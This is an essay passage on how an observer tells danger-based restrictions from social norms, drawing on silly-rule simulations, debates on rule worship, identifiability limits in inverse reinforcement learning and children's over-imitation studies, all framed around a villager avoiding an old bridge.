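Each simulated group starts with 100 members. In every round, the members pair up, one as a possible victim and the other as a bystander, and the program draws a rule at random. An outsider obeys the rule if the bystander punishes violations, and breaks it otherwise. Punishers lose a small part of their score to signal that they punish. If the rule is important, the victim gains one point when the outsider obeys and loses one when he doesn't. If the rule is silly, the victim's score doesn't change. Members can leave for good at any time and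 receive zero from then on.

If we ignore what members lose by signalling, they benefit from staying only if more than half of the bystanders are punishers. They don't know the share of punishers and have to estimate it from the bystanders they meet. Silly rules let them observe more bystanders without risking anything. The simulation adds silly interactions on top of the important ones, so in a group where 90 per cent of interactions are silly, a member sees about ten bystanders for every important interaction.

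Hadfield-Menell and colleagues first made 60 per cent of each group punishers, and made the members as confident of this as if they had observed fifty bystanders. Silly rules then did only harm. With a signalling cost of 0.02, a punisher loses 0.2 points by signalling ten times, as much as a victim can expect to gain from one important interaction (0.6 − 0.4). The groups with the most silly rules collapsed quickly.

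They then kept the share of punishers at 60 per cent but reduced members' confidence in their estimate of it to the equivalent of two observations. After meeting one bystander who doesn't punish, such a member lowers her estimate from 60 to 40 per cent, whereas a confident member would lower hers only to 59. Many people may therefore leave a good group after meeting a few bystanders who happen not to punish. When signalling placed little burden on members, about three quarters of the groups in which 90 per cent of interactions involved silly rules survived for 250 time steps, with an average of 50 members. Where silly rules were rarer, even the surviving groups lost most of their members before they stabilised. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 per cent, so that staying was a mistake, the groups with many silly rules broke up fastest.

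These benefits depend on the same people punishing both kinds of violation. If villagers who scold a bare-headed neighbour would ignore a theft, a newcomer learns little about whether theft is punished by watching them scold.

Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2021), in *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, found that practice is another possible benefit. Their agents begin with no knowledge and learn by trial and error. Eight at a time forage on a grid, where each berry is worth four points. One kind is poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats it, every further berry it eats is worth only one point. The delay makes it very hard for the agent to work out which berry caused the loss.

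The researchers trained some populations without any taboo, and these never learned to avoid the poison. In others, an agent that ate the poisonous berry appeared to the other agents in a different colour. Any agent could fire a beam at another. The agent that fired lost 20 points and its target lost 35, but if the target had changed colour, the agent that fired gained a net 15 points instead. A third set of populations had this taboo and another on a harmless berry.

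In both sets with taboos, the agents first became good at punishing and only then learned to avoid the forbidden berries. Those with two taboos had more violations to practise punishing. Later in training they ate fewer forbidden berries, even though twice as many kinds were forbidden, and they spent less time poisoned. The effect on total points was smaller, since every punishment reduces the group's total by 20 points. The populations with the silly rule scored higher only in the middle of training, and their advantage remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons in two of the ten periods into which the researchers divided training.

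Köster and colleagues chose the taboos themselves, so the study doesn't explain how silly rules arise. They also made punishment profitable, and *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* reports that paying people to punish made others less cooperative. In an experiment with 1,011 people, this effect disappeared when participants knew that punishers could punish only someone who had kept all the money.

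These agents illustrate how a taboo could outlast its reason even if nobody valued it for its own sake. They have learned to avoid the poisonous berry because other agents fire at those who eat it. If the berry became harmless but still changed the colour of agents who ate it, they would still do better to avoid it. None of the agents takes Hart's internal point of view, because they all punish to gain reward and comply to avoid losing it.

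Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw two lessons for someone learning a group's rules. The first is that important rules are likely to differ between places only when circumstances do, while silly rules can differ for no reason. The second is that when keeping every rule would be very burdensome, the learner should compromise on the silly ones first. To apply either lesson, the learner has to know which rules are silly. Arbitrary rules are useful in tests because learners can't guess them from their purpose, and *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses fifty of them to test language models.

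### The charge of rule worship

The utilitarian philosopher J. J. C. Smart objected in *Extreme and Restricted Utilitarianism* (1956) to what he called rule worship, which is keeping a rule even when breaking it would do more good. Suppose a midwife on her way to a birth wades through icy water because a rule forbids her to use the empty bridge beside her. If the rule exists to prevent accidents, and she knows that no accident can happen, obeying it only delays her.

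One answer is that firm rules make people predictable. A diner with a severe dog allergy can rely on a sign that says "No dogs allowed", but not on one that admits any dog the waiter finds harmless. Schauer accepts that predictability is sometimes a good reason to follow a rule but considers it overstated. It is weakest where everyone can recognise the exception as easily as the rule, as when the whole village can see that the planks are new. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that Anthropic's constitution for its AI models likewise credits clear rules with predictability but warns that they "can lead to poor outcomes when followed rigidly".

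People may also need a rule to coordinate. Suppose the villagers wade across in a group and hold on to one another against the current. Every family that switches to the bridge leaves fewer people to hold on to, which is a reason to keep wading that doesn't depend on the planks. But this reason would disappear if everyone moved to the bridge on the same day. Coordination can explain why no villager wants to change alone, but it doesn't show that the village should keep the rule. The silly-rules models don't show this either, because they favour pointless rules only when the rules are easy to follow, and a long detour through cold water is not easy.

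*Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) suggests treating rules as stored agreements that people can update. For example, a sign reserving a road for emergency vehicles may no longer matter once the emergency is over. A learner who understood the villagers' rule this way would ask what they would agree to now that the bridge is safe. That works well for rules adopted for their effects, but it would miss the point of the rule if an earlier generation had dedicated the bridge to the drowned.

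One reply is that people are fallible, so the midwife may be wrong about the bridge. Schauer compares a procedure that makes six mistakes in a thousand decisions with one that makes ten. If strict obedience leads to six mistakes and individual judgement to ten, obedience is better overall, even though each of the six looks foolish. Someone who knows that she tends to overrate her own judgement may sensibly decide in advance not to use it. But Schauer admits that the comparison won't always favour the rule. It also treats all decisions alike. If people rarely err in obvious cases and can tell which cases are obvious, they would do better still by using their judgement in those cases and obeying the rule in the rest.

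Fallibility gives the newcomer a better reason for caution than it gives the midwife. The newcomer worked out the rule by watching, so, like Chesterton's reformer, she may have missed its purpose. She therefore has a reason to ask the villagers before she crosses, but a much weaker reason to keep wading once they have answered.

Schauer himself relies more on the question of who is entitled to decide. The US Constitution sets a minimum age of thirty for senators. Even if Congress could choose a better age, most people would say it has no authority to ignore the text. Similarly, the newcomer may be right about the bridge and still not be entitled to open it. Smart's objection is stronger against someone who made the rule for herself, and Schauer agrees that rules have little role when one person both makes and applies them. But his answer assumes the village has authority over where a careful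 adult walks, which the newcomer may reasonably dispute.

The reasons for teaching a rule also differ from the reasons for obeying it. *The Deceptive Nature of Rules* argues that rules work best when people believe, not quite correctly, that they settle every case they cover. The village might therefore do well to teach its children never to set foot on the bridge, even though the midwife would do well to cross it. None of these replies fully resolves that difference.

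Reading a restriction as a norm doesn't mean keeping it forever, since a community can drop a norm. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that machines that learn norms from old material, such as children's stories that reflect the parenting of twenty years ago, could preserve a norm that the people around them have already dropped. The newcomer could make the same mistake if she settled on the ford in her first month and then stopped paying attention to what her neighbours thought of the bridge.

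## The view that behaviour in one environment cannot decide

People who trace restrictions to dangers and people who trace them to norms both think they know why the villagers wade. On a third view, someone who only watches the villagers can't know, because a belief about danger and a norm can produce exactly the same behaviour. When they do, a newcomer who watched the villagers at the ford for ten years in the same circumstances would understand their reasons no better than after a week.

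More data of the same kind would not solve this problem. Suppose someone weighs a sealed box with two coins in it. Repeating the weighing improves her estimate of their combined weight, but she will never learn what each one weighs. The separate weights aren't identifiable from that kind of data.

### The old bridge in numbers

The same thing can happen at the river. Suppose crossing by the bridge takes a villager 1 unit of effort and crossing by the ford takes 3. If she is afraid of the planks, she thinks they will collapse with probability 0.1, which would be as bad for her as 100 units of effort. The danger then adds 0.1 × 100 = 10, bringing the total for the bridge to 11. If she trusts the planks but holds an act norm against walking on them, crossing adds a penalty of 10 in guilt or disapproval, and the total is again 11.

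People don't always take the lower-cost route. One way to model this is to make the probability of each choice proportional to exp(−cost), so that high-cost choices are rare but possible. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a rule of this kind to describe demonstrators who pursue a goal imperfectly. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that economists derive the same formula for people who always choose what is best for them but respond partly to things the observer can't see, such as a sore knee.

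Under either explanation, the probability that a villager takes the ford is

exp(−3) / (exp(−3) + exp(−11)) ≈ 0.9997.

Suppose the newcomer starts out giving each explanation a probability of 0.5. An observation favours one explanation only if that explanation made it more probable than the other did, and both make a trip by the ford equally probable. She therefore stays at 0.5 after seeing one such trip or a thousand. She also stays at 0.5 if she sees somebody use the bridge, which happens on about one trip in 3,000 under either explanation.

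An observer who watches the villagers for long enough can learn the combined effect of the danger and the norm, but not how much each contributes. If p is the probability of collapse that the villagers believe in and n is the norm's penalty, their behaviour shows that 100p + n = 10. The observer could rule out no danger and a penalty of only 5, because crossing would then have a utility of −6 and villagers would cross on about one trip in 21. But she could not rule out a danger of 0.05 and a penalty of 5, or any other pair with the same total, so the tie does not depend on a particular choice of numbers.

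Economists have met this difficulty in the laboratory. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters have taken this as evidence that people prefer fairness. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski, 2004) works out the best offer for six kinds of proposer, who differ in what they want and in what they expect the other player to accept. If the sum is 12 dollars, they offer the following amounts.

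| How the proposer thinks the chance of acceptance rises | Wants only their own money | Cares equally about both players' money |
|---|---|---|
| From one half for an offer of nothing to certainty at 6 dollars | 3 | 6 |
| From zero for an offer of nothing to certainty at 6 dollars | 6 | 6 |
| From zero for an offer of nothing to certainty only at 12 dollars | 6 | 8 |

Four of the six proposers offer half, but two of those four don't care about the other player. An even split therefore can't show whether a proposer is fair or merely afraid of rejection.

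Manski also shows how a wrong assumption about people's beliefs can lead to a wrong conclusion about what they want. Suppose young people ignore their own ability when they predict how much schooling will raise their earnings. An economist who assumes they consider their ability may conclude from their choices that they don't care about earnings. Similarly, if the old bridge was sounder than the villagers thought, someone who assumed they knew the state of its planks would wrongly attribute part of their fear to a norm.

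### Many rewards for one policy

The same problem arises beyond bridges and bargaining. An agent's *policy* is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, and inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer a reward from it. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal, and found that there are many. Scobee and Sastry point out that these always include a reward of zero for everything, because every policy then does equally well. To get a single answer, Ng and Russell added a rule of thumb that prefers rewards under which the observed policy does better than the alternatives by as much as possible. This rule selects a reward, but doesn't guarantee that it is the demonstrator's. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch note that even perfect information about optimal behaviour wouldn't remove the ambiguity.

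Rawat and Rust explain it partly by counting. If a village has ten possible situations and two possible actions in each, a complete record of the villagers' behaviour consists of ten numbers, one probability for each situation. But a full description of what they want, where they think each action leads and how patient they are takes about two hundred numbers, too many for those ten to determine.

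Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can even produce a fitting reward mechanically, by using the logarithm of each action's probability as its reward. At the river, taking the ford would get a reward of almost 0 and stepping onto the bridge about −8. This reward reproduces the villagers' behaviour exactly, but it includes nothing about rotten planks, only an aversion to stepping onto the bridge, which is very close to an act norm. The same method works for any behaviour, including keeping one's hand off a hot stove. So the fact that an act norm fits everything the newcomer saw while the old bridge stood is little evidence that the villagers hold one.

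Rewards that fit the same behaviour can make different predictions when the dynamics change. After the carpenters finish, the mechanical reward predicts that the villagers will keep wading, while a reward that includes only effort and safety predicts that they will cross.

Inferring constraints instead of rewards doesn't avoid the problem, and some definitions of a constraint hide it. Scobee and Sastry define constraints as behaviours that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible". Their example is a car that never exceeds 100 km/h because of a speed limit and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because of its engine. Their method treats both as limits on what the car does. A driver who moved to a road without a speed limit or bought a bigger engine would need to know which limit came from the law and which from the engine.

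Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, accept that many constraints can explain the same demonstrations, and they describe the whole set of possible constraints instead of picking one. This keeps the learner from overconfidence, but the newcomer's set includes both "nobody may walk here" and "these planks are weak", and she still has to choose a route.

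How people treat delays can add to the ambiguity. Most models assume exponential discounting, in which each day of waiting reduces the value of an outcome by the same factor. Psychologists have found that people often discount hyperbolically, so that value falls steeply over the first few days and slowly after that, and people keep putting off what they had planned to do. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) proved that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about the reward to determine even which policy is best for it. A villager who means to test the new planks but puts it off every morning might wade for months, and an observer who assumed that he carried out his plans would probably conclude that he was following a norm.

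### Telling preferences from mistakes

In the numerical example, the villagers act fairly sensibly on their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could learn without assuming that people act even fairly sensibly. They describe a person as a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns wants into behaviour and includes all the person's biases, false beliefs and lapses. The observer sees only the behaviour.

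For any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward, because a planner can produce the same behaviour for every reward. So if the observer knows nothing about the planner, the villagers' wading is compatible with their wanting anything.

A natural response is to choose the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, and argue that this doesn't help. They construct three absurd pairs, each of which needs only a description of the behaviour and a few extra lines. In village terms, they are:

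- The villagers want nothing and wade by fixed routine.
- The villagers want only to do whatever they in fact do, and they do it.
- The villagers hate doing whatever they in fact do, and always choose what they hate most.

The routine resembles pure habit, and the desire to do exactly what one does resembles an act norm. A learner that judged explanations only by how short they are could therefore settle on one of these two without considering the planks.

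Two programs of nearly the same length can also give opposite explanations of a villager's behaviour. In one, she wants to stay alive and plans well, while in the other she wants to drown and plans as badly as possible. The argument doesn't establish that the sensible program is shorter.

The remaining step, that any sensible explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones, is more doubtful. Armstrong and Mindermann believe it but offer it as a conjecture. They argue that a full account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They also point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, between individuals, and within one person over time. This suggests that a sensible explanation is long. But human behaviour is also very complicated, and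 the shortest program that generates it may well do so using wants and beliefs. The sensible explanation would then be slightly shorter than the absurd ones, though a different choice of programming language could reverse the order.

One of their examples resembles the bridge more closely. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one possible hand could beat. Bob has been betting as if he had it. Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out that he is unlikely to have such a strong hand. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. These are opposite goals, but combined with different beliefs they lead to the same call. Someone who could read the procedure in her head, and knew what its symbols stood for, might see whether she was estimating Bob's cards or his mood. Armstrong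 and Mindermann concede that with a real Alice we would watch her in other situations, for example when she knew what Bob held, but they add that interpreting what she did there would already involve many assumptions.

Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem about *regret*, which is how far a learner falls short of the best possible result. If every reward is possible, then whatever the learner does, there is some reward under which its regret is at least half the worst possible regret. For the newcomer, the possible rewards would include one under which everybody hopes to fall into the river. The theorem is a good reason not to learn without assumptions, but it doesn't imply that someone with ordinary assumptions will do so badly.

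Armstrong and Mindermann propose giving the learner "normative assumptions" about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. (These have nothing in particular to do with norms about bridges.) They compare the need for these assumptions to Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is" alone. Because people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational, Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people already share such assumptions and didn't get them from observation alone.

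### Assumptions that break the tie

Economists usually choose between these explanations by assuming *rational expectations*, which means that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then measure the danger herself. If an engineer found that the old bridge would collapse one time in ten, the observer would set p to 0.1 and conclude that there was no norm. If he found the bridge perfectly sound, she would attribute all 10 units to a norm.

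Manski thinks this assumption is usually implausible, because the economists who study people often can't learn the probabilities, and ordinary people face the same difficulties. It would fail badly on Yasawa, where many women didn't know what harm the forbidden fish could do.

The observer can instead assume that she knows what people want, and infer what they believe. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players that did this. A server surely wants to win the game, so the researchers could infer from the direction of the serves how likely the players thought they were to win with each direction. The assumption is reasonable in tennis because nobody suspects that a norm restricts where players serve. At the river, the corresponding assumption would be that villagers care only about effort and safety. It would give p = 0.1 immediately, but only because it had already excluded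 a norm.

*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) is a recent attempt to do with less. In its model, attention is costly, and people decide how much to pay to their options. An economist can recover some of their preferences and the cost of attention even if their beliefs are wrong and she doesn't know what they are. Once she has all the preferences, she can in principle recover the beliefs too. But she can identify only certain features of one part of the preferences unless she already knows something about the beliefs. The problem is therefore still partly circular, and the progress depends on a specific theory of attention that may not fit the villagers.

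A good fit can't show that assumptions like these are true. *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2018) notes that, without certain extra restrictions, no data on choices and states could prove a broad class of economic models wrong. Rawat and Rust likewise warn that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still get the rewards wrong if the economist was mistaken about the one payoff she took as known. The numerical example has the same weakness, since it takes the effort of each route as known. If the villagers enjoy wading in company, the ford's net burden is less than 3, and the example overestimates both the danger and the norm.

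Every such model is also at least slightly wrong about how people make decisions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers should therefore ask how much error an inference can tolerate. They report that some researchers have tried to learn the model of the demonstrator from data instead of assuming it, and that one attempt, which learned the model and the reward in separate steps, ran into serious practical difficulties.

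None of this matters for every purpose. Skalse and Abate note that a program that only has to imitate someone doesn't need to know that person's real intentions. Some predictions about new circumstances are safe as well. Imagine that a flood raises the cost of the ford to 15 while the old bridge still stands. The bridge costs 11 under both explanations, so both predict that villagers will cross about 98 per cent of the time. The newcomer could predict this without knowing why they had avoided the bridge. (This works only if the norm acts like a price. If it were an exclusionary reason in Raz's sense, the flood would reveal that.)

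The newcomer can't predict from the old behaviour what villagers will do when the danger goes away and the norm, if there is one, stays. Manski proposes asking people directly what they believe, expressed as probabilities. If a villager put the chance of collapse at one in ten, that belief would explain the whole detour, but if the villager put it at zero, something else would have to explain it.

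### What one detour shows after the rebuilding

Another remedy is to change the environment. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that an experimenter who can choose the environments learns more about the reward. The carpenters' rebuilding at the river happens to be a useful experiment of this kind, because it removes the 10 units that came from danger and leaves the 10 that came from an act norm.

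If only danger matters, the bridge now has a penalty of 1 and the ford a penalty of 3, so a villager takes the ford with probability 1 / (1 + exp(2)), or about 0.12. Under the norm, that probability is still almost 1. A newcomer who starts from even odds and sees one villager take the ford should therefore raise the probability of a norm to 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 0.89, so she learns more from this one trip than she did in ten years under the old dynamics. After a second detour, the probability of a norm is about 0.99.

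A single crossing is even more informative. If either every villager holds the norm or none does, a crossing would lower the probability of a norm from 0.5 to about 0.0004. If one in ten villagers ignores the norm, a crossing lowers the probability only to about 0.09, while a detour still raises it to 0.88. Allowing for a few villagers who ignore the norm therefore greatly weakens the evidence from crossings but barely changes the evidence from detours.

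The figures also depend on how consistently people choose the easier route. If differences in effort affected their choices only a quarter as much, one detour would raise the probability of a norm to 0.70 instead of 0.89.

A more serious difficulty is that the walker may not know about the carpenters' work. If there is an even chance that he hasn't heard, and only danger matters to him, he will take the ford with probability 0.5 × 0.9997 + 0.5 × 0.12, or about 0.56. One detour would then raise the probability of a norm only to about 0.64. Even a hundred detours by the same man couldn't raise it above two thirds, because if he hasn't heard and nobody tells him, he will keep wading. Two detours by different people who hear news independently would raise it to 0.76, but in a small village people tend to hear news together or not at all. The newcomer would do better to watch one of the men who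 carried planks for the carpenters, since he would know about the work.

This is the same problem as telling preferences from mistakes, and it is why Armstrong and Mindermann doubt that observing someone in many environments is always enough. Changing the planks lets an observer tell a danger from a norm only if the observer knows how the change affects the villagers' beliefs.

The walker may also know more than the newcomer. Perhaps he has heard that the carpenters used green timber. His detour would look the same as that of a man who hadn't heard about the rebuilding, but the bridge would be unsafe in the first case and safe in the second. So even if the detour doesn't reveal a norm, it may be a reason to inspect the planks.

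### How to act while in doubt

The newcomer has to get to the fields whether or not she has settled the question. Let q be the probability she gives to an act norm still being in force, and suppose breaking it would be as bad as 10 units of effort, as before. Crossing saves her 2 units of effort compared with the ford, so its value relative to the ford is 2 − 10q, which is positive only if q is below 0.2. Even a 30 per cent chance that the norm is in force is therefore enough reason to take the ford, because an unnecessary detour is much less bad than an offence.

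She can also ask whether there is a norm. If she gets a true answer, she will cross when there is no norm and take the ford when there is one. If the conversation lowers her payoff by 0.5, asking is worth 2(1 − q) − 0.5, again compared with just taking the ford.

| Probability of a norm | Cross without asking | Ask first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 1.4 | Cross |
| 0.20 | 0 | 1.1 | Ask |
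| 0.50 | −3 | 0.5 | Ask |
| 0.64 (one detour, walker may not have heard) | −4.4 | 0.2 | Ask |
| 0.89 (one detour, walker has heard) | −6.9 | −0.3 | Take the ford |

For a single trip, asking is best when q is between about 0.06 and 0.75. A newcomer who has moved to the village will make many trips. If she expects to make a hundred, one conversation may save her 200 units of effort. She should then ask even when q is 0.89, because asking is still about 21 units better than wading every time. A resident who never asks is therefore probably making a mistake, though a visitor passing through can reasonably follow the locals without asking.

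The value of asking also depends on how reliable the answer is. If her neighbour is wrong one time in ten, whichever way he answers, then at q = 0.5 asking about a single trip is worth exactly as much as taking the ford. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues make a related point about robots that learn from people in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When both sides want the robot to learn, simply doing the task as well as possible while the robot watches is generally not the best way to teach it. The best joint strategies can include teaching and asking. Similarly, if the villagers have a rule, they could tell the newcomer, so that she has less to infer from their behaviour.

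New planks may also collapse. If they do so with probability r, crossing is worth 2 − 10q − 100r. Even without a norm, she should cross only if r is below 0.02. A 1 per cent risk of collapse deters her as much as a 10 per cent chance of a norm, and the two effects add up. The risk also reduces the value of asking about the norm. At r = 0.01 and q = 0.5, permission is worth half as much as before, and the conversation is only just worth having. At r = 0.02 she wouldn't cross even with permission, so she should ask the carpenters about the planks before she asks the neighbours about the norm.

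So far, staying off the bridge unnecessarily has lost her little. When it would lose her a lot, the default changes. If high water raises the loss from using the ford from 3 to 9, crossing the bridge saves 8 units, and if the planks are sound she should cross unless q is above 0.8. At even odds and with nobody to ask, she would have waded before but should now use the bridge. If she is fetching a midwife and the detour would lose her 30, she should cross even if she is certain there is a norm. She also has no reason to stop and ask, since no answer would change what she does. In general, she should give way to a possible norm when q, its probability, is above what she would gain by crossing divided by what she would lose by breaking the norm.

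This rule treats breaking a norm as a penalty that a large enough benefit can outweigh. The newcomer can get close to treating the norm as an exclusionary reason by setting the penalty very high. If the penalty is 1,000 instead of 10, she should take the ford on an ordinary day unless the probability of a norm is below 0.002. But an unlimited penalty would keep her off every bridge in the country, since she can never be certain that nobody objects.

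The rule also adds together harms to different people. The baby goes without if a mother withholds colostrum, but the mother is the one who has to face her mother-in-law if she gives it. A calculation that favours breaking the norm doesn't settle whether she should have to bear that alone.

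## What children take from watching adults

The newcomer at the river can't tell why her neighbours wade unless she assumes something about them. Children are in her position many times a day. They copy what the adults do without working out probabilities, and sometimes tell other people to copy it too. Psychologists have used this behaviour to try to find out whether children who learn a routine assume that it reflects how the world works or that people ought to do it that way.

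### Steps that do nothing

Much of the evidence concerns over-imitation, which means copying steps that visibly do nothing to reach the goal. Horner and Whiten discovered it in 2005 using a puzzle box with a treat inside. According to *‘Over-imitation’*, a review of 54 studies by Hoehl, Keupp and colleagues, an experimenter opened the box in front of 3- to 4-year-old children and young chimpanzees, mixing necessary actions with unnecessary ones. When the box was opaque, both species tended to copy everything, which was reasonable because they couldn't see what each action did. When it was transparent, the chimpanzees left out the useless actions, but the children still performed them.

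A routine with a useless step, such as tapping a box before opening it, is also a restriction, because it rules out opening the box without the tap. The restriction is factual if a child follows it because she believes the box won't open otherwise. If she believes that one mustn't skip the tap, it is normative. She may also just want to be like the adult, a motive that psychologists call affiliation and that fits neither definition. She taps the box in all three cases, so researchers had to find situations in which the motives lead to different behaviour.

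### A false belief about the box

Lyons, Young and Keil (2007) argued in *The hidden structure of overimitation* that children believe the useless step is necessary. In their view, a child who sees an adult handle an unfamiliar object on purpose automatically takes everything the adult does to it as part of how the object works. This is usually a good way to learn about tools, but it leads to false beliefs when the adult does something pointless.

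In one study, researchers tried hard to discourage children from copying needless actions. They trained 63 children aged three to five to spot such actions. For example, the experimenter would tap a jar with a feather before unscrewing the lid, and praise children who said the feather was unnecessary. Then he took a toy turtle out of a new, largely transparent object, again adding a useless step, told the child to get the turtle out any way she liked, and left the room. The children still strongly tended to repeat the useless step. Compared with 62 children who hadn't watched him, their odds of doing so were 147 times higher with one of the three objects, 22 times higher with another and 5 times higher with the third. The children who had been best at spotting silly actions in training copied just as often as the rest.

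The experimenter then announced that the study was over. Pretending to be in a hurry, he asked each child to check whether his assistant had put the turtles back. For two of the three objects, the children repeated the useless steps about as often as before. For the third, they repeated them less often, but still four times as often as children who had never seen the demonstration. In another experiment, directly warning children to ignore anything "silly and extra" made no significant difference.

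The most informative test used an object in two halves. The adult did something useless to one half and then got a toy turtle out of the other. Some children saw the halves joined by a connector, and others saw them with a gap between. Even babies expect that one object must touch another to push or pull it. Children who copy because they think the useless action helps should therefore copy less when there is a gap, while children who copy for fun should copy equally in both cases. The children copied much more when the halves were joined. With the gap, they did the useless action no more than children who had not watched the adult. However, the test involved only 29 children, and the difference was barely statistically significant (p = 0.04).

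The children cared about efficiency in other ways. Some saw the adult use an awkward handle to rotate a cage, which was a useless step. Of those who copied the step, 78 per cent found an easier way to turn the cage. They copied the effect on the cage but not the adult's movement, as we'd expect if they thought the cage had to turn before the turtle would come out.

### A puppet that skips the step

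If Lyons and colleagues are right, a child should give up the useless step after seeing someone succeed without it, just as a villager who feared the planks should change her mind when a neighbour crosses safely. A child who has learned the step as a norm has no reason to give it up, and may even object that the other person did it wrong.

In *Over-imitation is better explained by norm learning than by distorted causal reasoning*, Kenward, Karlsson and Persson (2011) asked children, before they acted, whether they would perform the useless action and why. According to Marsh, Ropar and Hamilton (2014), in *The Social Modulation of Imitation Fidelity in School-Age Children*, only 10 per cent of the five-year-olds justified the action by saying it would help, and the rest couldn't justify it. This is some evidence against the causal account, but it isn't strong evidence of a norm, since a child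 who had learned one might be expected to say "because you have to". Young children are also poor at explaining beliefs they do hold.

In Kenward's (2012) *Over-imitating preschoolers believe unnecessary actions are normative*, 48 children aged three and five sat with a puppet and watched an adult demonstrate a task that included an unnecessary action. The puppet then did the task without that action. Most of the children protested, many using words like "should" or "must", and some protested after the puppet had already reached the goal.

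Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2013), in *Why do children overimitate?*, set out what each explanation predicts in this situation:

| Why the child performs the useless step | When the puppet succeeds without it | On the child's next turn |
|---|---|---|
| She believes it is needed to get the result | She learns that it isn't needed and has nothing to protest about | She drops the step |
| She wants to be like the adult | She has no particular reason to protest | She keeps the step |
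| She believes it is part of doing the activity properly | She protests, even after the puppet has succeeded | She keeps the step |

They tested 48 three-year-olds and 47 five-year-olds with three games. In one, an adult first did something useless, turning a clock hand on a separate box, and then lifted barriers so that a marble rolled down and rang a bell. In the "goal" condition, she announced she was going to ring the bell. In the "method" condition, she first showed that lifting the barriers rang the bell, and then said she would do something else, called "daxing", which included turning the clock hand. The child had a turn, a puppet played once with the useless step and once without it, and the child had another turn.

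Every child copied the useless step at least once on the first turns, and all but one did so again after watching the puppet manage without it. The rate of copying fell somewhat between the two turns but remained high, and it was about the same in both conditions. Children protested in 29 per cent of the games in which the puppet left the step out, and hardly ever when it included the step. They protested more often when the puppet was supposed to be daxing than when it was supposed to be ringing the bells. The same was true of protests made after the bell had rung, which can't have come from a belief that the step was needed to ring it. So the two demonstrations led to about the same amount of copying but different views about whether others had to include the step.

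This is good evidence that some children learn a norm from a demonstration. It is weaker evidence about children in general, because about half of them never protested. Some of those may have been too shy to correct a puppet, and others may not have thought it had done anything wrong. The adult in the method condition also came close to telling the children that there was a convention, since the activity had a name and was presented separately from its result. The goal condition is more like the newcomer's situation, because nobody has told her that taking the ford is an activity with a proper form. When the researchers asked outright whether the puppet had played correctly, five-year-olds in the goal condition still called the omission wrong and the full routine right more often than chance, but three-year-olds did not. Keupp and colleagues suggest that children may be too quick to see norms,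 and call this "promiscuous normativity".

A protest also doesn't show what kind of rule the child has in mind. Kenward pointed out that "you should do it like this" can express a convention, or it can mean that this is the sensible way to get what one wants. Children can't tell which from the demonstration, and he concluded that they can learn that a step is obligatory without knowing why. A child who learned to avoid the bridge this way would tell others not to use it without any view on whether the reason was rotten planks or respect for the drowned, so she wouldn't know whether the obligation ended when the carpenters finished.

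Marsh and colleagues found further evidence that copying doesn't require a false belief. They showed 94 children aged five to eight how to do simple things with familiar objects, such as taking a toy duck out of a box, but added a useless tap or stroke. Although the children were told to be as quick as possible, many copied the useless action and afterwards rated it as silly. Older children copied more than younger ones, especially after watching a live demonstrator rather than a video. If children copied useless actions only because they misunderstood how objects work, they should do it less as they learn more about those objects.

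### Copying a stranger at the zoo

Social explanations have their own difficulty, because the experiment itself can put pressure on a child to copy. When an adult performs an odd series of actions, hands over the box and waits, the child could easily conclude that they are supposed to do the same. In *Social Learning in the Real-World*, Whiten, Allan and colleagues (2016) removed that pressure by placing a transparent puzzle box among the games at a research centre in Edinburgh Zoo. When a visitor came near, a researcher posing as another visitor slid a bolt off the top of the box and poked a stick into the hole underneath, which did nothing. Then she used the stick to pull a note out of a second hole, laughed at it, put it back and walked away.

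Of the 100 people who saw this and then got the note out themselves, 84 performed some or all of the useless actions, compared with 18 of 121 people who had seen nobody use the box. Children and adults didn't differ significantly, and none of the visitors had realised that they were in an experiment. Most pushed or dragged the bolt according to which the stranger had done.

The comparison wasn't perfectly random, because some visitors who were meant to see the demonstration started on the box too early, and the researchers counted them in the other group. But a difference of 84 against 15 per cent is far too large for that to explain. It is hard to see why an adult would want to bond with a stranger who had left, or would fear the disapproval of someone who apparently wasn't watching. The visitors had also seen only one person do it once, which is little evidence of a local custom. Whiten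 and colleagues think the visitors followed a policy of copying everything first and leaving things out later, on the assumption that other people's actions usually have a point. That would make the restriction factual at first, though held without much confidence. Following the policy takes little effort when a needless step lasts a few seconds, and nobody has shown that zoo visitors would copy one stranger's example if doing so were difficult or unpleasant.

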